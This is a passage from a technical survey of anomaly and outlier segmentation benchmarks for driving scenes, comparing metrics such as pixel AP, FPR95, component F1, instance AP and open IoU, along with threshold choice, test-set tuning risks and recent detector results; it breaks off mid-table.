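An experiment on the older RoadAnomaly photographs supports the approach. Inpainting outliers without shift gave an AP of 83.7 percent. Adding separate images with shift raised it to 87.6, combining outliers and shift in the same image in two steps raised it to 89.1, and generating both in one pass raised it to 90.2. Most of the gain came from first adding shift, and the later gains are too small to be certain with 60 test images. The result on ACDC-POC may be slightly too high, because image generators produced the outliers in both training and testing.

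The BRAVO challenge combined robustness and detection in a single ranking. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, report on nearly 100 submissions. The test images include real bad weather, synthetic raindrops and lens flares, the SegmentMeIfYouCan photographs, and Cityscapes scenes with inpainted outliers. A semantic score $S$ combines mIoU on known classes with five measures of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. An outlier score $O$ combines AP, FPR95 and a related measure. The ranking uses their harmonic mean:

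$$\text{BRAVO index} = \frac{2SO}{S+O}$$

This penalises one-sided models. An entry with $S = 66.3$ and $O = 22.5$ gets 33.6, compared with 44.4 for an ordinary average.

Across the submissions, the two scores were uncorrelated ($R = -0.05$). The winning team found that replacing the simple linear output layer of one network with a Mask2Former decoder raised $O$ from 83.4 to 92.1 but lowered $S$ from 70.0 to 49.7. The class labels did not get worse, since mIoU rose slightly from 77.6 to 78.2 percent, but the confidence values became worse at separating correct labels from wrong ones. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of correctly labelled pixels, the share of mislabelled pixels that also passed rose from 37.6 to 63.6 percent.

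The challenge rules may contribute to this trade-off, because participants submit only one confidence value per pixel for detecting both unknown objects and mistakes on known classes. A vehicle could use a separate value for each.

More varied training data did not resolve the conflict either. One version of PixOOD trained on Cityscapes alone scored $S = 46.1$ and $O = 83.5$. With added American driving images and smaller image crops, it scored $S = 52.3$ and $O = 72.7$. Better pretraining raised both scores. For a small network with a linear output layer, replacing ImageNet-1k pretraining with DINOv2 raised $S$ from 62.8 to 69.1 and $O$ from 47.6 to 70.6. Vu and colleagues conclude that strong pretrained networks matter most, but note that larger versions brought no clear further benefit.

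### A two-by-two test

BRAVO measures robustness and detection largely on different images. Its bad-weather photographs do not count towards the outlier score, so they cannot show whether fog hides an unknown object. To separate the effects, a test builder needs four versions of a scene:

| | No outlier | Outlier present |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar conditions** | A: empty road by day | B: bathtub on the road by day |
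| **Shifted conditions** | C: empty road at night | D: bathtub on the road at night |

The threshold should be set on separate ordinary images and stay fixed. FPR95 uses a new threshold for each test set, so it cannot show whether known content scored higher or outliers scored lower. In every version, the measurement covers the same patch of the image, which is the area inside the bathtub's outline in B and D and bare road in A and C.

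Suppose a detector flags most of this patch in 1 percent of scenes in A, 80 percent in B, 30 percent in C and 85 percent in D. These invented results answer several questions:

| Comparison | Question | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| C − A | How many false alarms does the shift cause? | 29 |
| B − A | Does the detector react to the object in familiar conditions? | 79 |
| D − C | Does it react to the object under the shift? | 55 |
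| D − B | Does it flag the object more or less often under the shift? | 5 |
| (D − C) − (B − A) | Does the shift weaken the reaction to the object? | −24 |

The empty roads show that at night the detector flags far more of everything and distinguishes the bathtub less well. Judged only on images with a bathtub, it seems to improve slightly. A benchmark that takes its inliers from familiar streets and its outliers from web photographs compares D with A, and would give the detector 84 points, 29 of which come from the shift.

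The last comparison needs the most data because it combines the uncertainty of all four versions. With 100 independent scenes in each, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \cdot 0.99 + 0.80 \cdot 0.20 + 0.30 \cdot 0.70 + 0.85 \cdot 0.15}{100}} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

A difference of −24 points is therefore well beyond chance, but a difference of −10 would not be. Photographing the same scenes in all four versions usually reduces the error.

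Each shift needs its own set of images, because a night photograph from a second camera would mix the effects of lighting and camera. The same street can't be photographed in two countries, so for a change of country it is easier to change the training data, as Laskar and colleagues did. Existing datasets can also supply some of the image sets. In ACDC-POC, the inpainted photographs correspond to D, and the originals, which have the same weather but no inpainted object, can serve as C.

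## Scoring a detector pixel by pixel and object by object

A detector produces a map of outlier scores, and each metric reduces that map to a single number. Two detectors can get the same result on one metric and very different results on another, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing what the metric measures.

### How rare outliers lower precision

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of outlier pixels and flags 5 percent of inlier pixels. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are outliers, depends heavily on the test set. The following calculation uses the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues counted and leaves out void:

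| | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier pixels (% of all pixels) | 13.83 | 0.23 |
| Inlier pixels (% of all pixels) | 82.17 | 81.13 |
| Flagged outlier pixels (95% of row 1) | 13.14 | 0.22 |
| Flagged inlier pixels (5% of row 2) | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| Precision | 13.14 / 17.25 = 76% | 0.22 / 4.28 = 5% |

The detector makes the same errors at the same rates in both columns. On RoadAnomaly21, three out of four flagged pixels are correct, while on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 19 out of 20 are false alarms. If $\pi$ is the outlier share of the scored pixels, TPR the share of outlier pixels flagged (the recall) and FPR the share of inlier pixels flagged, then

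$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The last factor is $0.95/0.05 = 19$ in both cases. The factor before it depends only on the images and is 0.168 for RoadAnomaly21 and 0.0028 for Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall, so it also depends on the outlier share. If inlier and outlier scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and their means are far enough apart to give the error rates above, the AP is about 96 percent with RoadAnomaly21's outlier share and about 63 percent with that of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. A lower AP on a second dataset therefore does not show that the detector works less well there.

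The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a random outlier pixel scores higher than a random inlier pixel. It does not depend on the share of outlier pixels, and in the same illustration it is 99 percent on both datasets. This makes AUROC easier to compare across datasets, but it can also make a detector look better than it is, because FPR divides the false alarms by a huge number of inlier pixels. To reach 76 percent precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the detector would have to cut its false alarms about sixtyfold, from 5 to 0.08 percent of inlier pixels, yet this could raise AUROC by at most one percentage point. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar points, still reports AUROC, alongside AP and FPR95.

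Ordinary driving has far fewer outliers than either dataset. If only one frame in a hundred looked like those in Fishyscapes Lost and Found and the rest held no outliers, precision would fall to about 0.05 percent. Anyone who knows a detector's TPR and FPR at one threshold can estimate its precision by putting a realistic outlier share into the formula. The estimate assumes that the FPR stays the same on the new images, but domain shift often changes it.

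### Two fixed points on the curve

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where a detector finds 95 percent of outlier pixels, so the hardest outlier pixels determine it. Laskar and colleagues tested two reconstruction-based detectors, JSR-Net and DaCUP, on the road-only version of the Indian ISSU images. The detectors have almost equal APs, at 85.7 and 85.5 percent, but FPR95 is 8.4 percent for JSR-Net and 100 percent for DaCUP. DaCUP reaches 95 percent recall only when it flags every pixel, presumably because more than 5 percent of the outlier pixels share the lowest score with ordinary road.

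Laskar and colleagues therefore add a measure that fixes the false alarms instead of the recall. For a score threshold $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{TPR5} = \mathrm{TPR}(\delta)\quad\text{with } \delta \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{FPR}(\delta) = 0.05$$

Over the whole ISSU images, RbA without auxiliary outlier data has a TPR5 of 93.6 percent and EAM, the other mask-based detector, has 94.4 percent, but their FPR95 values are 73.4 and 5.9 percent, respectively. RbA finds 93.6 percent of outlier pixels while flagging 5 percent of the inliers, but to find another 1.4 percent of the outlier pixels it has to flag another 68 percent of the inliers. On clear daylight images only, its FPR95 is 5.6 percent, so most of these hard pixels must be in the dark, rainy or foggy images.

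FPR95 suits a system that must not miss anything. Laskar and colleagues describe TPR5 as a measure for applications that need high precision, but the 5 percent false positive rate it allows is high when outliers are rare. In the single ISSU images, 2.18 percent of pixels are outliers and 89.6 percent are inliers. Even RbA with auxiliary data, whose TPR5 is 95.9 percent, has a precision of only 32 percent at that threshold. A false positive limit of 0.1 or 0.5 percent would be more informative for a vehicle that brakes when it detects an outlier.

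### Why large objects dominate pixel scores

Pixel metrics give every outlier pixel the same weight, so an object counts in proportion to its area. The outlier regions in RoadAnomaly21 range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest counts as much as 7,240 regions of the smallest size.

Suppose a test set contains one elephant of 190,000 pixels and ten boxes of 1,000 pixels each. A detector that marks the whole elephant but none of the boxes finds exactly 95 percent of the outlier pixels. If it also has no false positives, its FPR95 is zero and its AP is at least 95 percent, even though it missed ten of the eleven objects.

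Objects also look larger when they are close, so pixel metrics give the most weight to nearby objects, for which a warning comes latest. Chan and colleagues divided the outlier regions in both their datasets into eight size groups and found that detectors generally covered larger regions better. Pixel metrics therefore give little weight to small objects, which detectors generally cover worst.

### Scoring connected regions

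To count objects equally, Chan and colleagues score components. A component is a connected region of outlier pixels, where each pixel's eight surrounding pixels count as its neighbours. Let $G$ be the set of all outlier pixels in the ground truth, $g$ one component of it, and $P$ all predicted components that touch $g$, taken together. The adjusted intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{sIoU}(g) = \frac{|g \cap P|}{|g| + |P \setminus G|}$$

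where $P \setminus G$ is the part of the prediction that lies on no outlier at all. A prediction that also covers a neighbouring outlier therefore loses nothing for doing so. The component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and as missed otherwise.

False alarms need a separate measure, because they may touch no ground-truth component at all. For a single predicted component $p$, the positive predictive value is

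$$\mathrm{PPV}(p) = \frac{|p \cap G|}{|p|}$$

This is the share of the predicted region that covers real outliers. The region is a false alarm if its PPV is at most $\tau$. With TP for found components, FN for missed ones and FP for false alarms, the summary score is

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

The benchmark averages it over eleven values of $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

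A detector might predict a single region of 820 pixels that covers two boxes of 400 pixels each and the 20-pixel gap between them. By ordinary intersection over union, each box scores $400/820 = 0.49$ and would count as missed at $\tau = 0.5$. The adjusted version removes the other box from the denominator and gives $400/420 = 0.95$. The PPV of the prediction is $800/820 = 0.98$. Both boxes therefore count as found at every $\tau$, without a false alarm, and the averaged F1 is 100 percent.

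Chan and colleagues justify this by arguing that, for a vehicle, detecting which regions are blocked matters more than counting the objects that block them. The measure penalizes loose outlines more heavily. If a 400-pixel box lies inside a single predicted region of 1,000 pixels, both sIoU and PPV are 0.4. The detection succeeds only for $\tau$ = 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. At the other eight thresholds it counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so the averaged F1 is 3/11, or 27 percent, even though the vehicle would have received a warning in the right place.

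The 2021 detectors look different when judged by component scores instead of pixel AP. The table shows results on RoadAnomaly21, which has 262 ground-truth components in 100 images. SynBoost is a reconstruction method that also uses uncertainty estimates.

| Detector | Pixel AP (%) | Components found at τ = 0.5 | False alarms at τ = 0.5 | Averaged component F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 29 | 714 | 5.9 |
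| Embedding density | 37.5 | 86 | 1,485 | 9.2 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 109 | 1,225 | 12.9 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 84 | 1,114 | 11.5 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 147 | 421 | 34.5 |

Maximized entropy, the best detector, has an AP of 85.5 percent and a component F1 of 34.5 percent. It finds 56 percent of the components but raises about four false alarms per image. Loose outlines are not the main reason for these alarms, since 413 remain at $\tau = 0.25$, where each counted region lies at least three quarters outside any outlier.

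Small specks can produce many false alarms, since a false region of 60 pixels counts as much as one of 60,000. By default, the benchmark deletes predicted components below 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and below 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21. With this filter, SynBoost and road inpainting have nearly the same averaged F1 on RoadObstacle21, at 40.4 and 40.2 percent, but their scores fall to 19.2 and 9.3 percent without it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they based the limits on the sizes of the ground-truth components, which a participant would not know. The filter can also delete correct detections, because the smallest outliers have only 122 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 18 in RoadObstacle21.

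Splitting component scores by object size reveals differences that a total conceals. Laskar and colleagues did this on the single ISSU images, where the smallest group starts at 7 by 7 pixels:

| Outlier size | PixOOD, F1 (%) | EAM, F1 (%) | RbA, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 22.4 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| Small | 43.6 | 39.7 | 32.7 |
| Large | 51.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Very large | 20.3 | 68.2 | 69.9 |

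PixOOD does best on the two smaller size groups, although its pixel AP is far below the other two detectors'. The scores by size probably leave out most false alarms, because a false alarm has no true object size. Over all sizes, PixOOD's component F1 in daylight is 2.3 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for EAM. The table is therefore better evidence of which objects a detector finds than of its overall usefulness.

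### Scoring separate objects

Under component scores, a detector can mark a herd of sheep as a single region without penalty. *OoDIS* argues that navigation and planning need the individual animals, because each can move differently. It relabels RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found so that every object has its own mask. The count rises from 262 components to 739 objects in RoadAnomaly21 and from 388 to 557 in RoadObstacle21, though part of the second increase probably comes from 85 additional images.

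The main metric is instance AP, which shares its name with pixel AP but measures something else. A detector submits a list of object masks, each with a confidence value. A mask is correct if its ordinary intersection over union with a real object reaches a threshold of $t$ percent. Lowering the required confidence step by step produces a precision-recall curve in which objects, not pixels, are counted. The area under that curve is $\mathrm{AP}_t$, and the final score averages ten thresholds:

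$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t \in \{50,55,\dots,95\}} \mathrm{AP}_t$$

The single prediction around two 400-pixel boxes, which got a perfect component F1, fails completely here. Its overlap with each box is 0.49, just below the lowest threshold, so both boxes count as missed and the prediction counts as a false alarm.

Detectors that nearly solve the pixel task score poorly on the instance task. RbA with auxiliary data has a pixel AP of 94.5 percent on RoadAnomaly21. UGainS picks points from RbA's outlier regions and uses them to prompt Segment Anything for object masks, and its instance AP on the same images is 11.4 percent. Three years after RbA, Delić and colleagues still report a large gap for SAFe, with a pixel AP of 95.9 percent and an instance AP of 17.7 percent. SAFe's instance AP is 41.7 percent on RoadObstacle21, where most images show one or two objects.

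*OoDIS* also publishes the scores by object size:

| Object size (pixels) | UGainS, instance AP (%) | Mask2Anomaly, instance AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| Above 10,000 | 17.4 | 32.2 |
| All sizes | 25.2 | 13.7 |

UGainS leads overall, but Mask2Anomaly is clearly better on large objects. Every object of at least 10 pixels counts equally, but the overlap thresholds are harder to meet for small objects. If a mask extends one pixel too far on each side of a 20-by-20-pixel object, the overlap is $400/484 = 0.83$, which fails the three strictest of the ten thresholds. The same error on a 200-by-200-pixel object leaves an overlap of 0.98, which passes all ten. $\mathrm{AP}_{50}$ is therefore the fairer figure for small, distant objects, where the exact outline matters little.

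The overall mean weights each of the three datasets by its number of images. RoadAnomaly21 contributes 43 percent of the objects but only 13 percent of the weight, so crowded scenes hardly affect the mean. *OoDIS* also reports the number of predictions per image, to guard against detectors that submit masks in bulk, and average recall, the share of objects found when only the 1, 10 or 100 most confident predictions count. In the bounding-box version of the task, UGainS has an average recall of 39.1 percent with 10 predictions and 41.5 percent with 100, so allowing more guesses would recover few of the objects it missed.

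### Measuring the damage to known classes

A detector that flags part of a bus as unknown takes away a correct label. Outlier metrics count that pixel as one false alarm among millions of inliers, and ordinary mIoU ignores the detector altogether. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, introduced open-set intersection over union (open IoU) to measure this effect. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 percent of outlier pixels, then replace the class label of every flagged pixel with an additional label, number $K+1$. For each known class $k$,

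$$\text{open-IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k^{ow} + FN_k^{ow}}$$

Here $FP_k^{ow}$ includes outlier pixels that the detector missed and the network labelled as $k$. $FN_k^{ow}$ includes pixels of class $k$ that the detector flagged. Suppose a network labels 900 car pixels correctly, misses 50 and wrongly labels 50 others as car. Its ordinary IoU for "car" is $900/1{,}000 = 90$ percent. If the detector now flags 90 of the correct car pixels and misses 30 outlier pixels that the network calls "car", the open IoU is

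$$\frac{810}{810 + (50+30) + (50+90)} = 79\%$$

Grcić and colleagues average over the $K$ known classes and leave out the outlier class, so that a perfect detector would leave the ordinary mIoU unchanged. The difference between the two scores therefore measures the performance lost to imperfect rejection. It can understate this loss, because a detector that happens to flag inlier pixels the network had mislabelled removes false positives from the wrong class, which raises the score.

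The result depends strongly on the threshold. Laskar and colleagues compute open IoU at 95 percent recall and again at 5 percent false positives. These are their results for two detectors trained with auxiliary data and tested on the ISSU dashcam frames:

| Measure | EAM (%) | PEBAL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mIoU | 59.5 | 57.8 |
| Open IoU at 5% false positives | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Outlier pixels found at 5% false positives | 84.4 | 77.1 |
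| Open IoU at 95% recall | 6.7 | 46.2 |

At 5 percent false positives, both detectors reach the same open IoU. EAM finds more outliers, but its open IoU is 3.8 points below its ordinary mIoU, compared with 2.1 points for PEBAL. At 95 percent recall, it flags so many inlier pixels that almost none of the segmentation remains. Laskar and colleagues warn that a detector can avoid any drop by flagging nothing, so open IoU should be reported with recall. *DriveOSS* takes a similar precaution for lidar by reporting a separate IoU for the outlier class.

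Open IoU can also fall sharply when few pixels are affected, because it gives every class the same weight. A few thousand flagged pixels make little difference to "road" but can remove most of "bicycle" or "traffic sign". On the single ISSU images, with Indian training data and a threshold at which each method flags 5 percent of inlier pixels, PixOOD drops from 65.8 to 60.9 percent and SAFe from 64.5 to 45.6. SAFe suppresses alarms on common background classes such as road and sky, so its false alarms probably fall mostly on the other classes.

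StreetHazards and ISSU are among the few outlier benchmarks that label the known classes separately, as this metric requires.

### Choosing the threshold

AP and AUROC cover all thresholds, but component F1 and open IoU need one. Unless a participant submits finished masks, SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the threshold with the best pixel-level F1:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}(\delta)\cdot\text{recall}(\delta)}{\text{precision}(\delta)+\text{recall}(\delta)}$$

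The benchmark computes precision and recall on the test labels, which a vehicle does not have. The resulting component scores therefore describe how a detector could perform if someone had used those labels to set its threshold.

This default treats all detectors alike, whatever the scale of their scores, and nobody has to guess a threshold for images with hidden labels. It also means that a detector with good scores isn't marked down for a badly chosen threshold. Chan and colleagues varied the threshold for six detectors and found that the default usually came close to the best component F1. The largest shortfalls were 2.8 points for maximized entropy on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.1 points for maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21. This supports using pixel F1 to choose the threshold, but it does not show how much a detector would lose if the threshold were chosen without the test labels.

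In 2019, Angus and colleagues proposed a related metric, MaxIoU, the highest value of $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$ over all thresholds. Since this ratio equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, it peaks at the same threshold as pixel F1. They compared this threshold with the one that maximises TPR minus FPR, a common choice for ROC curves. The MaxIoU threshold was generally higher and flagged fewer pixels, because IoU penalises false alarms more heavily. On scores from 0 to 1, the two thresholds differed by 0.039 on average.

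FPR95 and open IoU at 95 percent recall rely on test labels too, since nobody can measure recall without labelled outliers. A deployed system has two other ways to set its threshold:

- **Ordinary images.** The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold on validation images without outliers. This needs no assumption about what the unknown objects will look like, but a new camera or night-time driving can change the actual rate.
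- **Validation outliers.** Delić and colleagues choose the threshold for SAFe's object masks by the best pixel F1 on a validation set. This takes missed outliers into account but works only if future outliers resemble those in the set. The public validation parts of RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 have only 16 and 45 outlier regions, and Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on them.

A benchmark can report component F1 at two thresholds, the best one and one fixed beforehand on ordinary images. In a hypothetical example, one detector scores 50 percent at its best threshold and 47 percent at the fixed one, while another scores 55 and 30 percent. The second detector has the better score map, but the first is safer to deploy because it performs better when the threshold is chosen in advance.

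### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Metric | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do outlier pixels score higher than inlier pixels on this test set? | Pixel AP | Outlier share of the scored pixels |
| How many false alarms does nearly complete detection cost? | FPR95 | Results by lighting and weather |
| How much does the detector find at a tolerable false-alarm rate? | TPR at a fixed FPR | Precision at a realistic outlier share |
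| Does it find regions of every size? | Component F1 | Missed regions, false alarms, size filter and threshold |
| Does it separate neighbouring objects? | Instance AP | AP50 and results by object size |
| Does rejection damage the known classes? | Open IoU | Ordinary mIoU and outlier recall at the same threshold |

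## Running the benchmark and reading its results

Even a well-chosen metric gives a misleading score if developers have tuned their detector on the test images, which can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be 3.7 points too high. With three settings, it will be 1.7 points too high. In practice, scores on the same images share much of their error, so the bias is smaller but still upward.

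### Protections against tuning to the test

Blum and colleagues give another reason to keep test outliers secret. Suppose the ordinary street images (A) and the test outliers (B) are both public. One developer builds a detector that separates A from anything else, while another trains a classifier that only separates A from B. Both can get the same score on B, so the score can't be used to tell which would flag an object found in neither set. The detector that Bevandić and colleagues trained in 2018 to separate Cityscapes from ImageNet behaved like the second classifier, and it flagged nearly all the ordinary traffic in Vistas.

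Fishyscapes therefore publishes only small validation sets, which participants may use to set parameters but not to train. They submit an executable program instead of predictions, so they do not receive the hidden images. This also lets the organisers rerun old programs on the objects gathered later for the Web sets. Other benchmarks protect less of the material:

| Benchmark | Public | Hidden | Participants submit |
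|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes | 130 labelled images | 1,275 images and the Web sets | A program |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | All images, with labels for 40 extra ones | Labels of 427 test images | Predictions |
| WildDash | Test images | Test labels | Predictions, at most three times |

Chan and colleagues publish their test photographs, so a participant can see elephants and pianos in them and choose auxiliary data to match. A participant could also outline the objects in 100 images by hand. Fishyscapes Lost and Found has a different weakness: its hidden images come from a dataset whose object labels were already public. WildDash limits repeated tuning by capping submissions at three, and it requires the same parameters for every frame.

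*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports results for a new detector on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, measured against labels that the organisers still withhold. The benchmark's website directs participants to a public leaderboard and submission instructions.

The re-evaluation on new objects may have stopped. *Anomaly Segmentation on Fishyscapes Web Oct. 2020 v1 (test)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores for the October 2020 edition, all dated March 2021. The 2026 papers discussed below report no scores on a later edition.

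The listed scores suggest that re-evaluation was useful. The version of embedding density with several layers had an AP of 78.9 percent in March 2019, while the score listed for the October 2020 edition is 29.2 percent. Wizwand does not identify which version of the method it lists, and both the objects and the editing had changed between the two dates. Even so, a developer who saw only the March 2019 score would have expected far too much.

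### Validation scores and hidden-test scores

Chan and colleagues provide 10 labelled images for RoadAnomaly21 and 30 for RoadObstacle21 so that participants can check that their software works with the benchmark. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* also uses them to compare detectors. The table shows its AP values next to hidden-test values from Chan and colleagues and Mu and colleagues:

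| Detector | RoadAnomaly21, 10 validation images (%) | RoadAnomaly21, 100 test images (%) | RoadObstacle21, 30 validation images (%) | RoadObstacle21, 327 test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 40.4 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| PEBAL | 53.1 | 49.1 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| SynBoost | 68.8 | 56.4 | 81.4 | – |
| Maximized entropy | 80.1 | 85.5 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| Maskomaly | 94.1 | 93.4 | 88.5 | – |

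On RoadAnomaly21, the five detectors rank in the same order on the validation images as on the test images, but individual scores differ by up to 12 points. On RoadObstacle21, softmax confidence scores almost three times as high on the validation images as on the test images. Differences in implementation or in the share of outliers may explain some of these gaps. The validation images can be used to tell a weak detector from a strong one, but not to predict test scores.

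Many recent comparisons on Fishyscapes rely on the public images. The *Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set* (2019) has been free to download for seven years, so developers have had ample time to tune their detectors on it. RPL+CoroCL, a version of RPL, has a validation AP of 70.6 percent. OpenCodePapers' unofficial leaderboard, *anomaly-detection-on-fishyscapes-l-f*, lists the same detector at 54.0 percent without naming the split. The hidden test would explain the gap if the lower score comes from it.

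### Different scores under the same name

Published tables can also mix versions of a detector. For RbA on the hidden RoadAnomaly21 test, Delić and colleagues list an AP of 94.5 percent, Mu and colleagues list 90.9 percent, and Galesso and colleagues list 86.1 percent for the version without auxiliary data. A new detector's apparent lead over RbA can therefore change by more than 8 points depending on which value its developers cite.

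The differences for PixOOD are much larger. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Delić and colleagues give it an AP of 40.6 percent, while Mu and colleagues list 93.6 percent. On the older RoadAnomaly set, the two values are 66.4 and 96.4 percent. The higher numbers may come from scoring only the road.

An experiment by de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, shows how much the scored area can matter. They ran small versions of PixOOD on the original Lost and Found test images and scored the same output twice:

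| Backbone | Road region, AP (%) | Whole image, AP (%) | Road region, FPR95 (%) | Whole image, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.46 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 70.49 |
| DINOv3, small | 78.86 | 0.31 | 14.61 | 62.11 |

Outliers make up only about 0.12 percent of all pixels in these images, so both whole-image APs are close to chance. The whole-image test is harsh because the original labels cover only the road and the obstacles, so everything else counts as inlier, including background objects that fit no Cityscapes class. But such objects cannot fill most of a street scene, so the high FPR95 also reflects many real false alarms.

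Scoring is limited to the road in SegmentMeIfYouCan's RoadObstacle21 dataset, but not in its RoadAnomaly21 dataset or in Fishyscapes. De Martino and colleagues state that both benchmarks score only the road, so readers should check the scored area in the benchmark's own description.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The next table lists hidden-test results on SegmentMeIfYouCan reported by Delić et al. and Mu et al. UNO (2024) is a mask-based detector. UEM (2025) and FlowCLAS (2026) estimate how probable a pixel's features are.

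| Detector | Pretrained features or network | Auxiliary outlier data | RoadAnomaly21, AP (%) | RoadAnomaly21, FPR95 (%) | RoadObstacle21, AP (%) | RoadObstacle21, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | DINOv2 | Yes | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |
| UNO | Mask2Former | Not recorded | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| SAFe | DINOv3 | No | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |
| UEM | DINOv2 | Yes | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.1 |
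| RbA | Mask2Former | Yes | 94.5 | 4.6 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| FlowCLAS | DINOv2 | Yes | 94.3 | 6.6 | 94.2 | 0.1 |
| PixOOD | DINOv2 | No | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |

SAFe reaches this level without auxiliary outlier images, although it uses SAM3, a pretrained model that outlines objects from points or text prompts. LARAD trains on more conventional synthetic outliers and on more than 6,000 images in which ordinary roadside objects, cut from Cityscapes, lie on the road.

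Pixel metrics are close to their ceiling on both tracks. A RoadObstacle21 image has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, of which about 39 percent are inliers. SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04 percent therefore corresponds to about 320 wrongly flagged pixels per image, while the obstacles cover about 2,500. Fishyscapes Static is even closer to the ceiling, where Delić and colleagues report an AP of 99.6 percent for SAFe, apparently on the 30 public images.

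Other tests leave much more room for improvement:

| Test | Best result reported by Delić and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Small objects with the whole street scored (Fishyscapes Lost and Found) | AP 89.1%, by UNO with SAFe's post-processing |
| Separate objects in RoadAnomaly21 (OoDIS) | Instance AP 17.7%, or 26.3% with the loosest overlap threshold |
| Separate objects in Fishyscapes Lost and Found (OoDIS) | Instance AP 32.6%, or 51.6% with the loosest threshold |
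| Indian dashcam video, whole image (ISSU) | AP 54.2% after Indian training, 37.2% after Cityscapes training |

The Fishyscapes result also shows that a better AP can come with more false alarms. For SAFe, post-processing raised AP from 60.4 to 81.3 percent but raised FPR95 from 2.5 to 11.0 percent. UNO improved on both measures, with AP rising from 81.8 to 89.1 percent and FPR95 falling from 1.3 to 1.1 percent.

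A test can also be near its ceiling on only one metric. On PANIC, a driving benchmark that labels each unknown object and its category, the best AP is 95.7 percent, but the lowest FPR95 is 23.4 percent.

### Rankings that change with the test set

In 2021, maximized entropy beat SynBoost on RoadAnomaly21, with an AP of 85.5 percent to 56.4 percent. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, SynBoost did better, with 64.9 percent to 44.3 percent. Maximized entropy also leads on the RoadObstacle21 validation images, where the objects are small, as they are in Fishyscapes, so object size alone does not explain the reversal. A more plausible cause is that Fishyscapes scores buildings and other background, while RoadObstacle21 scores only the road.

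Such reversals persist among recent detectors. UNO is ahead of RbA on RoadAnomaly21 but behind it on RoadObstacle21. Among the detectors in the table above, LARAD has the highest AP on RoadAnomaly21 but the second lowest on RoadObstacle21. Mu and colleagues report that it also falls behind on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and explain that it is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles because it relies on the scene's layout.

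Changing which part of the image is scored can reverse the ranking of two detectors, even on the same images. On the ISSU dashcam frames, with both detectors trained on Indian images, PixOOD has an AP of 83.1 percent and RbA 57.2 percent when only the road is scored. When the whole image is scored, PixOOD falls to 6.2 percent and RbA to 37.7 percent. A developer should therefore choose a detector by its results on the test closest to the intended use, because averaging AP over benchmarks would hide these differences.

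### What a small test can establish

A perfect result on a few images is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose the system fails on a negative image when it leaves more than a fixed share of the image unflagged. If it fails on none of $n$ independent images, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the same limit as for object types earlier. This limit is 18 percent for the 15 negative images in the first WildDash set, 2.1 percent for the 144 in WildDash 2, and 1 percent for 300 images.

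One failure in 15 images raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 18 to 28 percent. Showing that fewer than one image in 10,000 fails would take about 30,000 independent images without a failure.

Frames from one scene are not independent, because they share the object, the road and the light. If each scene has $m$ frames and the outcomes of two frames from the same scene have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames provide about as much information as

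$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. The Lost and Found test part has 1,203 frames, or about 93 per scene. If $\rho$ were 0.5, they would be worth only about 26 independent images. If every frame in a scene had the same outcome, they would be worth 13, one for each scene.

The following limits apply to a detector that never fails. They use the scene counts of Chan and colleagues:

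| Test set | Images | Scenes | Limit if all images are independent (%) | Limit if only scenes are independent (%) |
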